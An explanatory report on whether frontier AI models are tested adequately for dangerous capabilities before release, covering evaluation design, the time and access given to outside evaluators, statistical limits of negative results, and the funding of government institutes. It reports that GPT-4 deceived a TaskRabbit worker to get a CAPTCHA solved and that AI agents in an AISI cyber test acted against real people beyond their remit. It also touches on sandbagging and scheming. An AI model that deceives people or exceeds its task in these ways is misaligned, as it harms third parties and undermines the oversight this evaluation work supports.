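# Whether AI Models Are Adequately Tested for Dangerous Capabilities Before Release

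## What the tests are for and what adequate testing would require

A dangerous-capability test assesses whether an AI model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as helping a person build a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks or operating on its own outside anyone's control. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, run these tests before they release a new model and allow some outside organisations to run others. The results bear on which safeguards a model needs and whether the company should release it.

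Developers need such tests because a large language model picks up its skills in training, and the people who trained it often learn only afterwards what it can do. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) set out the early case for deliberately looking for dangerous skills. It covers harm on a very large scale, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The paper distinguishes dangerous-capability tests, which measure what a model is able to do, from alignment tests, which measure whether it tends to do harm with those abilities. Both matter because a malicious user could do harm with a capable model even if the model is well behaved. The paper's rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that its own behaviour goes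 wrong.

### Simple cases from GPT-4

OpenAI's work on GPT-4, released in March 2023, gives a simple example in each of the main domains. The *GPT-4 System Card*, a type of report that developers publish with a new model, describes how one outside tester connected GPT-4 to a literature search, a molecule search, a chemical synthesis planner and a tool for checking whether a compound was on sale. The tester asked for an unpatented compound similar to dasatinib, a leukaemia drug, and for a supplier. GPT-4 found alternatives that were for sale. Dasatinib is a benign starting point, but the same steps could lead to a substitute for a dangerous compound. The tester ordered one of the proposed chemicals and received it at home, although the supplier had required a university or laboratory address.

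OpenAI hired security experts to test whether GPT-4 could help with cyberattacks by finding weaknesses in software and writing programs to exploit them. The model could explain some weaknesses when the source code was short enough for it to process at once, but it did poorly at writing the exploits. A common format for such tests is the "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model has to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system, which makes success easy to score automatically. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has used this format extensively. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* warns that performance varies greatly from one cyber skill to another, so a low score in one area proves little about the others.

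Autonomous action was the most speculative domain in 2023. OpenAI gave early access to GPT-4 to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation. ARC staff put the model in a software loop that let it run code, reason in steps and delegate work to copies of itself. They wanted to know whether such a program, given a rented server and a little money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself more robust. One task required the model to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block programs. GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker provided the answer. ARC still found the versions it tested ineffective at replicating on their own. Tests of whether a model can do AI research belong with this domain because a model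 that can build or adapt other AI systems could give them dangerous skills.

These results are long out of date as a guide to what models can do. By August 2026, OpenAI was considering whether a new model had crossed the highest cyber threshold in its rules.

### One test from threat to decision

The design of a test depends on the details of the threat it addresses. One such threat is a person with only introductory training in biology who wants to make a biological weapon. One developer uses almost this description as its threshold, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Evaluators work out how the model's help could lead to harm, which AISI calls risk modelling, and look for the points where a beginner would get stuck.

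Evaluators cannot safely test the dangerous activity itself, so they choose proxy tasks, such as questions about laboratory procedures that a beginner would get wrong. Experts in the field then have to judge whether success on these tasks tracks the ability that matters. Some tasks may not, and the Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, gives the example of questions about pathogens, which may measure general knowledge of microbiology and reveal little about the ability to make a weapon. If the concern is misuse by beginners, the prompts should also read like a beginner's, and AISI suggests taking them directly from recorded conversations between beginners and AI systems. A more direct method is the human uplift study, in which evaluators compare how well people do a harmless proxy task with the model's help and with ordinary tools such as internet search. These studies take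 a long time and need careful design, and evaluators cannot run one for every skill.

Evaluators also need the right version of the model. The public version is trained to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal does not show whether the model could have answered. Evaluators therefore want a helpful-only model, which lacks the trained refusals but is otherwise as close as possible to the one the company will release. Developers save many versions, called checkpoints, during training, and an early checkpoint may be less capable than the final model.

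The next step is elicitation, the work of getting the model to perform at its best. Evaluators reword the prompts, adjust the model's settings, give it tools such as internet access, and train it further on questions from the field. AISI said its own methods still fell far short of the performance a well-motivated attacker could get from a model. To score the answers, experts write a marking scheme and another language model applies it, after its marks have been checked against those of human experts. A raw score means little by itself, so evaluators compare it with the scores of human beginners or specialists, or of earlier models.

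Then they compare the result with a capability threshold, a level of ability that the developer set in advance. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the policy under which it tests its models, has two such levels. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before deployment, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development too, as The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains. The developer whose threshold describes the beginner in biology lists benchmarks to run but no score that would trigger safeguards, so somebody has to judge whether the results cross the threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave the developer 10 per cent for quantitative thresholds.

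At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group can recommend approving deployment, testing further or strengthening the protections, but the company's leadership makes the final decision, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. This process can involve considerable judgement. On 7 August 2026, the company announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It based this on internal evaluations from the previous few days and experts' assessments, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company was holding back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because there had not been enough time to meet its safety standards.

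### Missed capabilities and false alarms

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines a false negative as a dangerous capability that testing fails to detect, and a false positive as an overestimate of what the model can do. A false positive can result from a poorly chosen task, such as a capture-the-flag exercise that rewards puzzle-solving more than real skill at attack. It can also result from tuning prompts on the same questions used to score the model, which is why AISI keeps separate sets of questions. A false positive leads to needless delay or overcautious restrictions. A false negative can lead to the public release of a dangerous model that everyone believes is safe.

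Chance alone can produce a false negative. Suppose a model has a one in fifty chance of succeeding at a harmful task on each independent attempt. An evaluator who tries ten times will see only failures about 82 per cent of the time (0.98 to the tenth power). A determined user who tries two hundred times has a 98 per cent chance of at least one success. AISI notes that expert testers usually try each scenario only once.

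Weak elicitation is harder to notice, because nobody knows in advance which technique will bring out a hidden ability. Shevlane and colleagues recall that GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps could significantly improve its performance. Any test from before that discovery would have understated what GPT-3 could do. ARC's test of GPT-4 had a similar gap, because ARC could not train the model further and never had the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and solve problems better. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to do the further training and test the released version before anyone could reliably judge that version.

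A failure to find a capability is evidence about one version of a model, with certain tools, after a certain amount of effort. The Frontier Model Forum lists treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence among the common faults of safety arguments. A negative result is stronger evidence when skilled people have tried hard to overturn it, and when the tasks show how close the model came to succeeding. To show how close a model came, AISI recommends giving partial credit or breaking a hard task into smaller ones. A model that fails at the last of ten stages calls for a different response from one that fails at the first, although both score zero on the whole task.

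### Who does the testing

Companies do most of the testing themselves. Their staff know how a model was developed and have more access to it than any outsider, and Shevlane and colleagues thought nothing could replace this work. In-house teams can also test throughout development, which matters when releases are frequent. OpenAI runs a growing set of automated tests to keep pace, and experts do slower "deep dives" to check that those tests measure the right things. The weakness of in-house testing is that the company has an interest in the results.

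Private evaluators bring specialised skills and a second opinion. METR, a nonprofit, tests models' ability to act autonomously and do AI research. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers' intentions, and the nonprofit SecureBio tests models' knowledge of biology. Such groups can check whether a developer's evidence supports its conclusions, test the same claims by their own methods, or provide expertise that the developer lacks. These tasks differ a good deal in how much independence they require. The Forum distinguishes helping a company design its internal tests, which extends the company's capacity, from examining the company's safety claims. The field is small, and one estimate in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, from September 2026, puts it at a few dozen organisations worldwide.

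Government institutes, such as Britain's AISI and the US Commerce Department's CAISI (which became CAISSI in autumn 2026), can draw on secret information about weapons and the people who might seek them. They can also help the rest of the government prepare for future developments. AISI did not claim its tests could certify a model as safe, and thought the science was too young for that.

Voluntary outside testing of this kind grew from the work on GPT-4. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022 and that month began recruiting outside experts, more than 50 in all, in fields from biorisk and cybersecurity to law and education. ARC tested both GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude (METR, *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts*, 17 March 2023). ARC's evaluation team later became METR, which has insisted that these early tests should not be called audits. They were informal pilots under a non-disclosure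 agreement. The team had neither the right nor the duty to tell outsiders what it found, and there was no formal expectation that the findings would inform the release. The UK institute began building its team in November 2023 and went on to test several models before their release. In September 2026 executives of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, pledged to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that by November OpenAI had agreed to give four outside groups "deep access" to its internal models and systems.

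### Conditions for adequate testing

Adequate testing depends on several conditions, and any of them can fail while the others hold. Time is the easiest to check. AISI's tests take from a few days for automated ones to several weeks for full expert work. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard of minimum conditions for outside evaluations, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. When the testing happens also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who see only the final checkpoint, shortly before release, come too late for dangers that arise while the company is already using the model internally.

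Evaluators need access to the model and to information about it. Charnock and colleagues label the most limited access AL1, where evaluators can only ask the model questions and read its answers, and the fullest AL3, where they can also examine its inner workings and full documentation. They then need money and skill to use this access. Few people combine skill in elicitation with deep knowledge of biology or security, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that outside assessment has no settled source of funding.

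Adequate testing also depends on who chooses the model version and the test dates, who may publish the findings, and who decides what follows from them. Developers currently hold most of this control. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". These terms affect both an evaluator's independence and what its work can change. Even an excellent test protects nobody if no result could delay a release or add a safeguard.

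The other sense of control is containment, the measures that keep a model under test from affecting systems and people outside the test. Shevlane and colleagues warned in 2023 that a badly managed test of whether a model can spread itself could end with the model doing so. The TaskRabbit worker whom GPT-4 misled during a test was a real person. In August 2026 AISI reported a more serious case, in which AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations took sustained action against real people, beyond the remit of their task. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its work only after tightening internet access and adding real-time monitoring, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

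Adequate testing also requires valid measurement, meaning that a score reflects what the model could do in the world. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes Anthropic's view that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Scores can be misleading when a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour, or when containment restricts what it can do. AISI had given its agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and the agents used that access to cause harm. An evaluator who cuts the connection makes the test safer but may underestimate what the model could do for an attacker who is online.

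## How much time and access outside evaluators have received

Outside evaluators have usually had between a few days and three weeks to test a leading AI model before its release. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, assessed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before it came out on 3 September 2026. OpenAI had agreed to give SecureBio five business days, but it got four (six calendar days) and reduced the scope of its assessment, according to a disclosure quoted by NPR.

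The figure is public because SecureBio helped write AEF-1, the voluntary standard for outside evaluations, and follows it. SecureBio commits to publishing how long it had access and which model versions it could use, and to saying so when it thinks the access was too limited to judge a model properly. Readers cannot usually expect this much disclosure. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the forum behind the standard, told NPR that transparency in the field is "quite poor overall right now".

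SecureBio had fairly broad access to Astra. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), SecureBio tested a pre-release checkpoint, a helpful-only version and two configurations with safeguards in place. For the capability tests, OpenAI switched off its safety classifiers, the separate programs that block dangerous prompts and answers. The system card gives no dates for this work.

### Documented testing windows

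For many pre-release tests, no one has published how long the evaluators had. The security company Irregular ran three sets of cyber tests on Astra and praised OpenAI for the depth of evaluation it allowed, but Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives no testing dates. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, on OpenAI's previous flagship, lists the model versions but not how long SecureBio had access.

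*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the Substack writer miclchen, lists testing durations that developers and evaluators have published. A language model compiled the list and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual entries could be wrong. SecureBio gives the same dates for GPT-5.5 in its own report, and Charnock and colleagues found a matching figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Anthropic's system card. Most other entries below rely on miclchen's quotations from the original documents.

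| Model and release | Evaluator | Time | Access | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | SecureBio | 4 business days (5 agreed) | Pre-release, helpful-only and safeguarded versions | NPR; OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Irregular | Not published | Three sets of cyber tests | Irregular |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 (limited release) | SecureBio | Not in its summary | Several checkpoints and a helpful-only version; filters off | SecureBio |
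| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Two checkpoints; filters off, trained refusals intact | SecureBio |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | Not listed | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One-week window | Not listed | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | Not published; no formal assessment | Two checkpoints | miclchen |
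| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | Not listed | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One-week window | Not listed | miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | First checkpoint on 4 November | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week | Early snapshot (AISI) | Charnock and colleagues; miclchen |
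| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | First checkpoint four weeks before release | miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | Not listed | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | An earlier checkpoint | miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week | Not listed | miclchen |
| *History:* o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days (12 for o1-mini) | Not listed | miclchen |
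| *History:* GPT-4o, May 2024 | OpenAI's outside testers | About 2.5 months before launch, inferred | Successive snapshots | miclchen |
| *History:* Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Outside groups | "A number of weeks" | Queries only | miclchen |

Some of these figures count calendar days and others count working days, and an evaluator who receives a model a week before launch may not have a week to test it. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and had preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. That is 17 weekdays up to the preliminary results and 20 up to the day before release, but miclchen could not establish whether METR still had access in the last few days.

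The access periods listed for 2026 are shorter than the three weeks METR had with GPT-5, but most involve other evaluators and other kinds of test, so it is fairer to compare periods for the same evaluator and developer. AISI had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 and three working days with its successor less than three months later. SecureBio had GPT-5.5 for eight calendar days, six of them weekdays, and Astra for six calendar days. Access time fell in both cases, but two cases are weak evidence of a trend.

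In July 2026, some testers told Axios for its article *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. He expected the problem to get worse.

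Apollo Research's experience with Claude Opus 4.6 is the clearest case of too little testing time. Apollo, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, received one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January. Anthropic released the model on 5 February, but Apollo has indicated that it had less time to test than those dates suggest. Apollo would have had to develop new experiments, which it expected to take a significant amount of time, so it decided "to not provide any formal assessment" at that stage, according to Anthropic's system card, as quoted by miclchen.

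Apollo's decision at least made the gap in testing visible. When an evaluator runs only the tests that fit into the week and publishes the results, readers may think the testing was more thorough than it was. SecureBio avoided this with Astra by disclosing that it had cut the scope. Neither Apollo's decision nor SecureBio's disclosure supplied the missing evidence, and Anthropic released Opus 4.6 without Apollo's assessment.

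The published testing periods may not be typical of the industry. Developers may be more likely to disclose a long period than a short one, which would make the table overstate how much time evaluators usually get. Evaluators who felt rushed may also be more likely to publish their dates, which would have the opposite effect. Nobody outside the companies can tell which effect is larger.

### The benchmark of 20 business days

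AEF-1 describes at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, as "often necessary" for the stages of an outside evaluation of "substantially novel systems". The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives the same minimum for outside evaluations in Appendix 3.4, describing it as "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods".

Both texts leave room for exceptions. A developer could argue that a small update to a familiar model is not substantially novel, or that a quick automated test is not among the "most" methods that need a month. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model released a little over three months after GPT-5, may be such a case, and METR's two weeks with it look easier to defend than two weeks with a new flagship model would. SecureBio had a fifth of the benchmark period to test Astra, and the argument is hard to make there because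 OpenAI called Astra the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed.

Charnock and colleagues read the EU text more strictly, as requiring companies that sign the code to provide at least 20 days for most evaluations. In January 2026 they found no leading developer that had given outside evaluators more than 20 days. Among the recent entries in the table, METR's time with GPT-5 comes closest, and it reaches 20 weekdays only if METR could use the model until the day before release.

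Charnock and colleagues judge that in one to three weeks, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed for technical reasons. AISI's estimate of the time its tests need is consistent with this. In four days, an evaluator can learn how a new model scores on questions the evaluator wrote for an older one, but can rarely follow up a surprising answer with a new experiment.

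### What each level of access lets an evaluator find

More days help only if evaluators can do useful things with the model. Charnock and colleagues therefore divide an evaluator's access into three parts: time, what the evaluator can do with the model, and what the developer tells the evaluator about it. They combine the three into levels of access.

At AL1, evaluators have "black-box" access, limited to prompts and answers, but they still get much more than an ordinary customer. They can use several checkpoints and a helpful-only version, read the model's written reasoning and switch off the safety classifiers. The developer also shares some basic information, such as the model's standing instructions, the dangerous topics its training data covered and a statement about its own test results. OpenAI once gave METR such a statement, confirming that METR's findings did not contradict the company's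 internal ones.

AL1 lets evaluators find obvious dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. The model's written reasoning can also help them tell whether it failed a task because it lacked the ability or because it held back. But evaluators can try only a tiny share of possible prompts, so their results depend on how well they choose. Prompting has also proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off.

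AL2 adds "grey-box" access. Evaluators can train the model further on their own data, which may bring out abilities that prompts alone do not and so gives a more reliable estimate of the most the model can do. They can also see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model is to produce each possible next piece of text, so they can detect a small chance of a dangerous answer without waiting for it to appear. The developer also explains in more detail how it ran its own tests.

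At AL3, evaluators have "white-box" access to the model's inner workings. They can read and change its activations, the internal signals it produces as it processes a text, and they receive the developer's full test reports and transcripts. Researchers have used white-box methods to uncover dangerous abilities that prompting missed. Evaluators can also use these methods to look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. The evidence for these methods comes from models that anyone can download. Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried them on a closed commercial model, so the benefit there is likely but unproven.

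The paper suggests that AL1 might be enough for a minor update, AL2 for a model with a significant jump in ability, and AL3 for a step change or when the release depends on the result. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach" because it is unlikely to pose significant security risks, and existing technical and legal safeguards can probably deal with any that remain. OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, have already granted parts of AL2 by giving the British and American government institutes several versions of their safety classifiers, along with details of the classifiers' design and known weak points.

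The paper is less clear about time. It lists at least 20 business days even for AL1, the lowest level, yet describes evaluators at that level as having too little time to rerun tests or design new ones. If AL1 requires the 20 days, SecureBio's tests of Astra did not reach it, although SecureBio had much of the model access that AL1 includes.

SecureBio's three assessments of OpenAI models show how a change of access can affect an evaluation. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI disabled the external filters, but the model kept its trained refusals. It refused so often on a set of protein-design tasks that SecureBio found it difficult to draw conclusions from the few remaining runs. It also refused, fully or partly, 23 per cent of the time on a test that asked it to design DNA fragments that would get past DNA sellers' safety screening.

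SecureBio also had a helpful-only version of GPT-5.6 Sol. The version meant for launch refused the DNA-screening task outright. SecureBio reported that the helpful-only version got past a commercial screening program on the large majority of attempts and set a new record on the test, although its method would be inconvenient for a criminal to carry out.

Evaluators need the safeguarded version as well. In SecureBio's tests, GPT-5.5 refused fewer harmful prompts than GPT-5.4, but only the GPT-5.4 results included the safety classifiers, so SecureBio could not say how GPT-5.5 would behave once released. SecureBio had access to Astra both with and without safeguards. Evaluators' access to OpenAI's models therefore improved between April and September 2026, but they had less time for testing.

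### How short windows and rate limits weaken a negative result

Some of what evaluators lose when testing time is short can be calculated. If a model has the same chance *p* of completing a dangerous task on each independent attempt, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest success rate compatible with those failures at 95 per cent confidence is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent, because any higher rate would produce *n* straight failures less than one time in twenty.

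Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, *p* is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large. A model that fails 30 times out of 30 may therefore still succeed on up to about 10 per cent of attempts. After 300 failures out of 300, the limit is about 1 per cent.

SecureBio ran most tasks about ten times on GPT-5.5, and those in its protein-design set at least 20 times. If a model fails a task on all ten runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, or 14 per cent if it fails on all 20. An average over many questions is far more precise. SecureBio's virology test has 322 questions, and running each ten times gave GPT-5.5 a score of 52.0 per cent, plus or minus 0.3. Having few runs is a problem mainly when a single rare success would matter, as with a working cyberattack.

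Limits on use can matter as much as the number of days evaluators get. Developers usually give outsiders access through an API, which lets the evaluator's software send requests to the model, but they cap the rate of requests. According to Axios, researchers often have to share a single API connection with other testers, so they quickly reach the cap.

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator has ten tasks, each attempt takes four hours, and the cap allows five attempts at once. Working around the clock, the evaluator can make 30 attempts a day. Over six calendar days, the length of SecureBio's window for Astra, that gives 18 attempts per task. If all 18 fail, the upper limit on the model's success rate at that task is about 15 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Evaluators also have to connect their software and repair broken tests. If this takes three of the six days, only nine attempts per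 task remain and the limit rises to 28 per cent. If a second evaluator also takes half of the capacity, the limit rises to around 50 per cent.

With 20 business days, or about 28 calendar days, the same three lost days hardly matter. The evaluator can make 75 attempts per task and lower the limit to about 4 per cent. Lowering it to 1 per cent on all ten tasks would take 3,000 attempts, or 100 days at this rate. A developer who raised the cap tenfold could cut that to ten days, so a higher cap may sometimes help an evaluator more than a later release date.

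Four-hour attempts are short by current standards. OpenAI reports that in one internal test, Astra took 29 hours to produce its first working attack on a web browser. The company's experts then found that the browser version lacked some of its normal protections, and adapting the attack to the official version took another 12 hours. An evaluator with a single connection could fit four 29-hour attempts into six days, but would have recorded only failures if each attempt had been stopped after one working day.

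The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, the chance of success is constant, the scoring is correct and the model is trying. In practice, attempts with the same prompt and tools tend to fail for the same reason. Three hundred failures with a poor prompt put an upper limit of 1 per cent on the success rate *with that prompt*, but a better one might succeed half the time. The 3/*n* figure measures only the uncertainty that chance would leave after perfect elicitation, so the real uncertainty is larger.

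Deeper access can make up for some of the lost time. Charnock and colleagues point out that log-probabilities let evaluators reach a statistically sound result with fewer attempts. This works best for short answers. A cyberattack may involve thousands of steps and many routes to success, so the probability of one route gives little idea of the model's overall chance of succeeding.

### Why developers limit time and access

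Security is the strongest of developers' good reasons for caution. An unreleased model is a valuable secret, and a helpful-only version would be useful to a criminal who got hold of an evaluator's password. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes seven kinds of risk, including theft of the model, stolen login details and access that continues after the evaluation has ended. Google supported the work, which was done at RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, and drew on 39 experts, some of them from AI companies.

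Charnock and colleagues add some less obvious dangers. Researchers have shown that log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design. Evaluators who work for several companies might also unintentionally pass one developer's know-how to another. The concern grows with a model's abilities. After OpenAI determined that Astra might reach the company's highest cyber threshold, for example, it began encrypting the model's checkpoints and tightened internal access to them.

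These risks explain limits on the depth of access better than limits on its length. An evaluator who has had a model for four days learns few new secrets on the fifth. Still, longer access gives a thief more time, and Hurel and colleagues count time limits among the basic principles of secure access. They also warn that developers now restrict access because the risks are poorly understood, which leaves evaluators without the information they need. Possible remedies include accounts that expire automatically, secure rooms at the developer's offices, and connections that allow deeper tests while the model stays on the developer's servers.

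Long evaluations also take up company staff time and can delay a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest a dedicated contact person and standard terms to reduce the burden. Competition gives companies a reason to avoid delays, and evaluators have little power to insist on more time because they depend on developers' goodwill for access. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, says outside assessments should be carried out "where appropriate", which leaves each company to decide when a model needs one.

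A more technical objection to early access is that models keep changing until shortly before release, so a developer who hands over a model 20 business days early may give evaluators something quite different from the final product. Evaluators can deal with this by starting on an early checkpoint and repeating the most important tests on a later one. SecureBio had two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 and ran its knowledge tests on the newer one. This approach works only if the developer provides the later version in time. METR spent all seven of its days with GPT-4.5 on an earlier checkpoint.

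Evaluators who worked with checkpoints throughout development would have more time and could also catch dangers that arise inside the company. Apollo Research argues that tests just before release miss these dangers. Axios reported that Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, expects a capable model with harmful aims to do damage as early as training or internal tests.

Evaluators can do more in a short testing period when they have worked with the developer before. SecureBio and Irregular had both tested GPT-5.6 Sol before they tested Astra, so they already had their tests, their software and a set of results for comparison. Irregular reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same version of the test. An evaluator starting from nothing could hardly have produced this comparison in a few days. Experience helps less when evaluators need to investigate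 something their existing tests do not cover. Apollo had tested an earlier Anthropic model only months before Opus 4.6, but still needed experiments that it had no time to develop.

Developers can also let evaluators continue testing after release, when the evaluators have no deadline and can test the product as customers use it. This is most useful when the first release is small. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited set of trusted organisations on 26 June 2026, and SecureBio then tested its safeguards against biological misuse. SecureBio reported that the model refused 66 per cent of high-risk prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90 per cent. Because the release was limited, the general public did not have the model when SecureBio found this weakness, although the trusted organisations already did.

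## What testing costs and who pays for it

The US Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The British government planned to spend £60 million, or about $80 million, on AISI in 2026/27. Both sums are small next to the spending of the companies whose models these bodies test. Anthropic alone had more than $12 billion in operating expenses last year, according to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*, which works out to CAISI's yearly appropriation about every seven hours.

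### CAISI's budget and the proposals to raise it

CAISI's total for fiscal 2026 was closer to $15 million, because it also had a $10 million loan for fiscal 2025 and 2026 from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology improvements at federal agencies. The think tank IFP and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* both use the $15 million figure. In July 2024, the fund awarded $13.8 million to the Commerce and Energy departments together, according to GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024), and CAISI's loan appears to come from that award. Fiscal 2026 ended on 30 September, so without a new award CAISI has only what Congress appropriates.

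In June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill that would write CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year for it from fiscal 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient". He offered an amendment for $100 million a year but withdrew it, saying it was not yet possible to know exactly how much CAISI needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer also reports a procedural obstacle, a rule that keeps such bills under a ceiling, currently $20 million, set by the House Appropriations Committee.

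IFP priced the staff, computing and programmes that CAISI's duties require. It estimated that a "limited" CAISI, which would run basic evaluations and write baseline standards, would cost $26 million a year. The $20 million in the bill would not quite pay for that. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with $20 million, CAISI could do roughly what it does now, a little better and a little more often.

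Even this increase is uncertain, because an authorisation only permits spending, and Congress provides the money in a separate appropriations bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's version for fiscal 2027, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), was still a draft on 12 November 2026, six weeks into the fiscal year.

### AISI's budget

DSIT (2025), the British government department that funds AISI, lists £66 million for the institute in 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. The £66 million that commentators often quote is therefore last year's figure. An opinion article in Mint mentions an annual budget of about £66 million and £240 million that AISI received in 2025. The £240 million matches the total for the four years from 2026/27, so adding it to the £66 million would not give AISI's budget for a single year.

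DSIT describes the £60 million a year as funding to maintain AISI's current operations. Because the amount is flat, it will buy a little less each year as prices rise. If inflation is 2 per cent a year, £60 million in 2029/30 will buy what £56.5 million buys in 2026/27.

The government changed this plan in October 2026, when HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI to test new AI systems and develop technical standards. Professional Security's *Budget comments* reports that the chancellor included the sum in his Budget. The Treasury's announcement gives no period for the money, although it does for some other items, such as £23 million over three years for research on AI and the economy. The £120 million would raise AISI's annual budget from £60 million to £100 million if the government spread it evenly over the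 three financial years from 2027/28, or to £180 million for a single year if AISI received it all in that year.

Some of AISI's money pays for things other than testing models. For example, it launched a £5 million fund in March 2025 that gives outside researchers up to £200,000 per project, according to DSIT's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. The projects include protecting critical infrastructure and keeping AI systems under human oversight. CAISI also sets standards and advises other agencies. Neither total shows how much a government spends on dangerous-capability tests alone.

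### Why reports disagree about the gap

Transformer reports that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts AISI's budget at about eight times CAISI's. The figures differ mainly because Transformer includes a loan in CAISI's budget, while Associated Press counts only the $10 million appropriation.

Neither outlet states the British figure it used, so these may also differ. The table shows the ratio for each combination, using CNA's October 2026 exchange rate of £0.7472 to the dollar.

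| AISI's budget | CAISI at $10 million | CAISI at $15 million |
|---|---|---|
| £60 million ($80 million), planned for 2026/27 | 8.0 times | 5.4 times |
| £66 million ($88 million), for 2025/26 | 8.8 times | 5.9 times |

The Associated Press's ratio fits the £60 million best, and Transformer's fits the £66 million. If the loan has run out, eight is the better figure for 2026/27, but the extra £120 million could soon make eight too low.

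The gap in staff is smaller. Transformer puts AISI's staff at more than three times CAISI's but gives no headcount for either. AISI reports more than 100 technical staff, plus others working on policy, operations and strategy. Associated Press reports that CAISI has lost staff.

### Private evaluators and developers

These comparisons cover only government bodies. They leave out private evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio, as well as the developers' own teams, who do most of the testing, so the public budgets are a poor basis for estimating what the whole field spends. Anthropic's $12 billion indicates the company's size but not its spending on safety tests, because it covers everything from computing to salaries.

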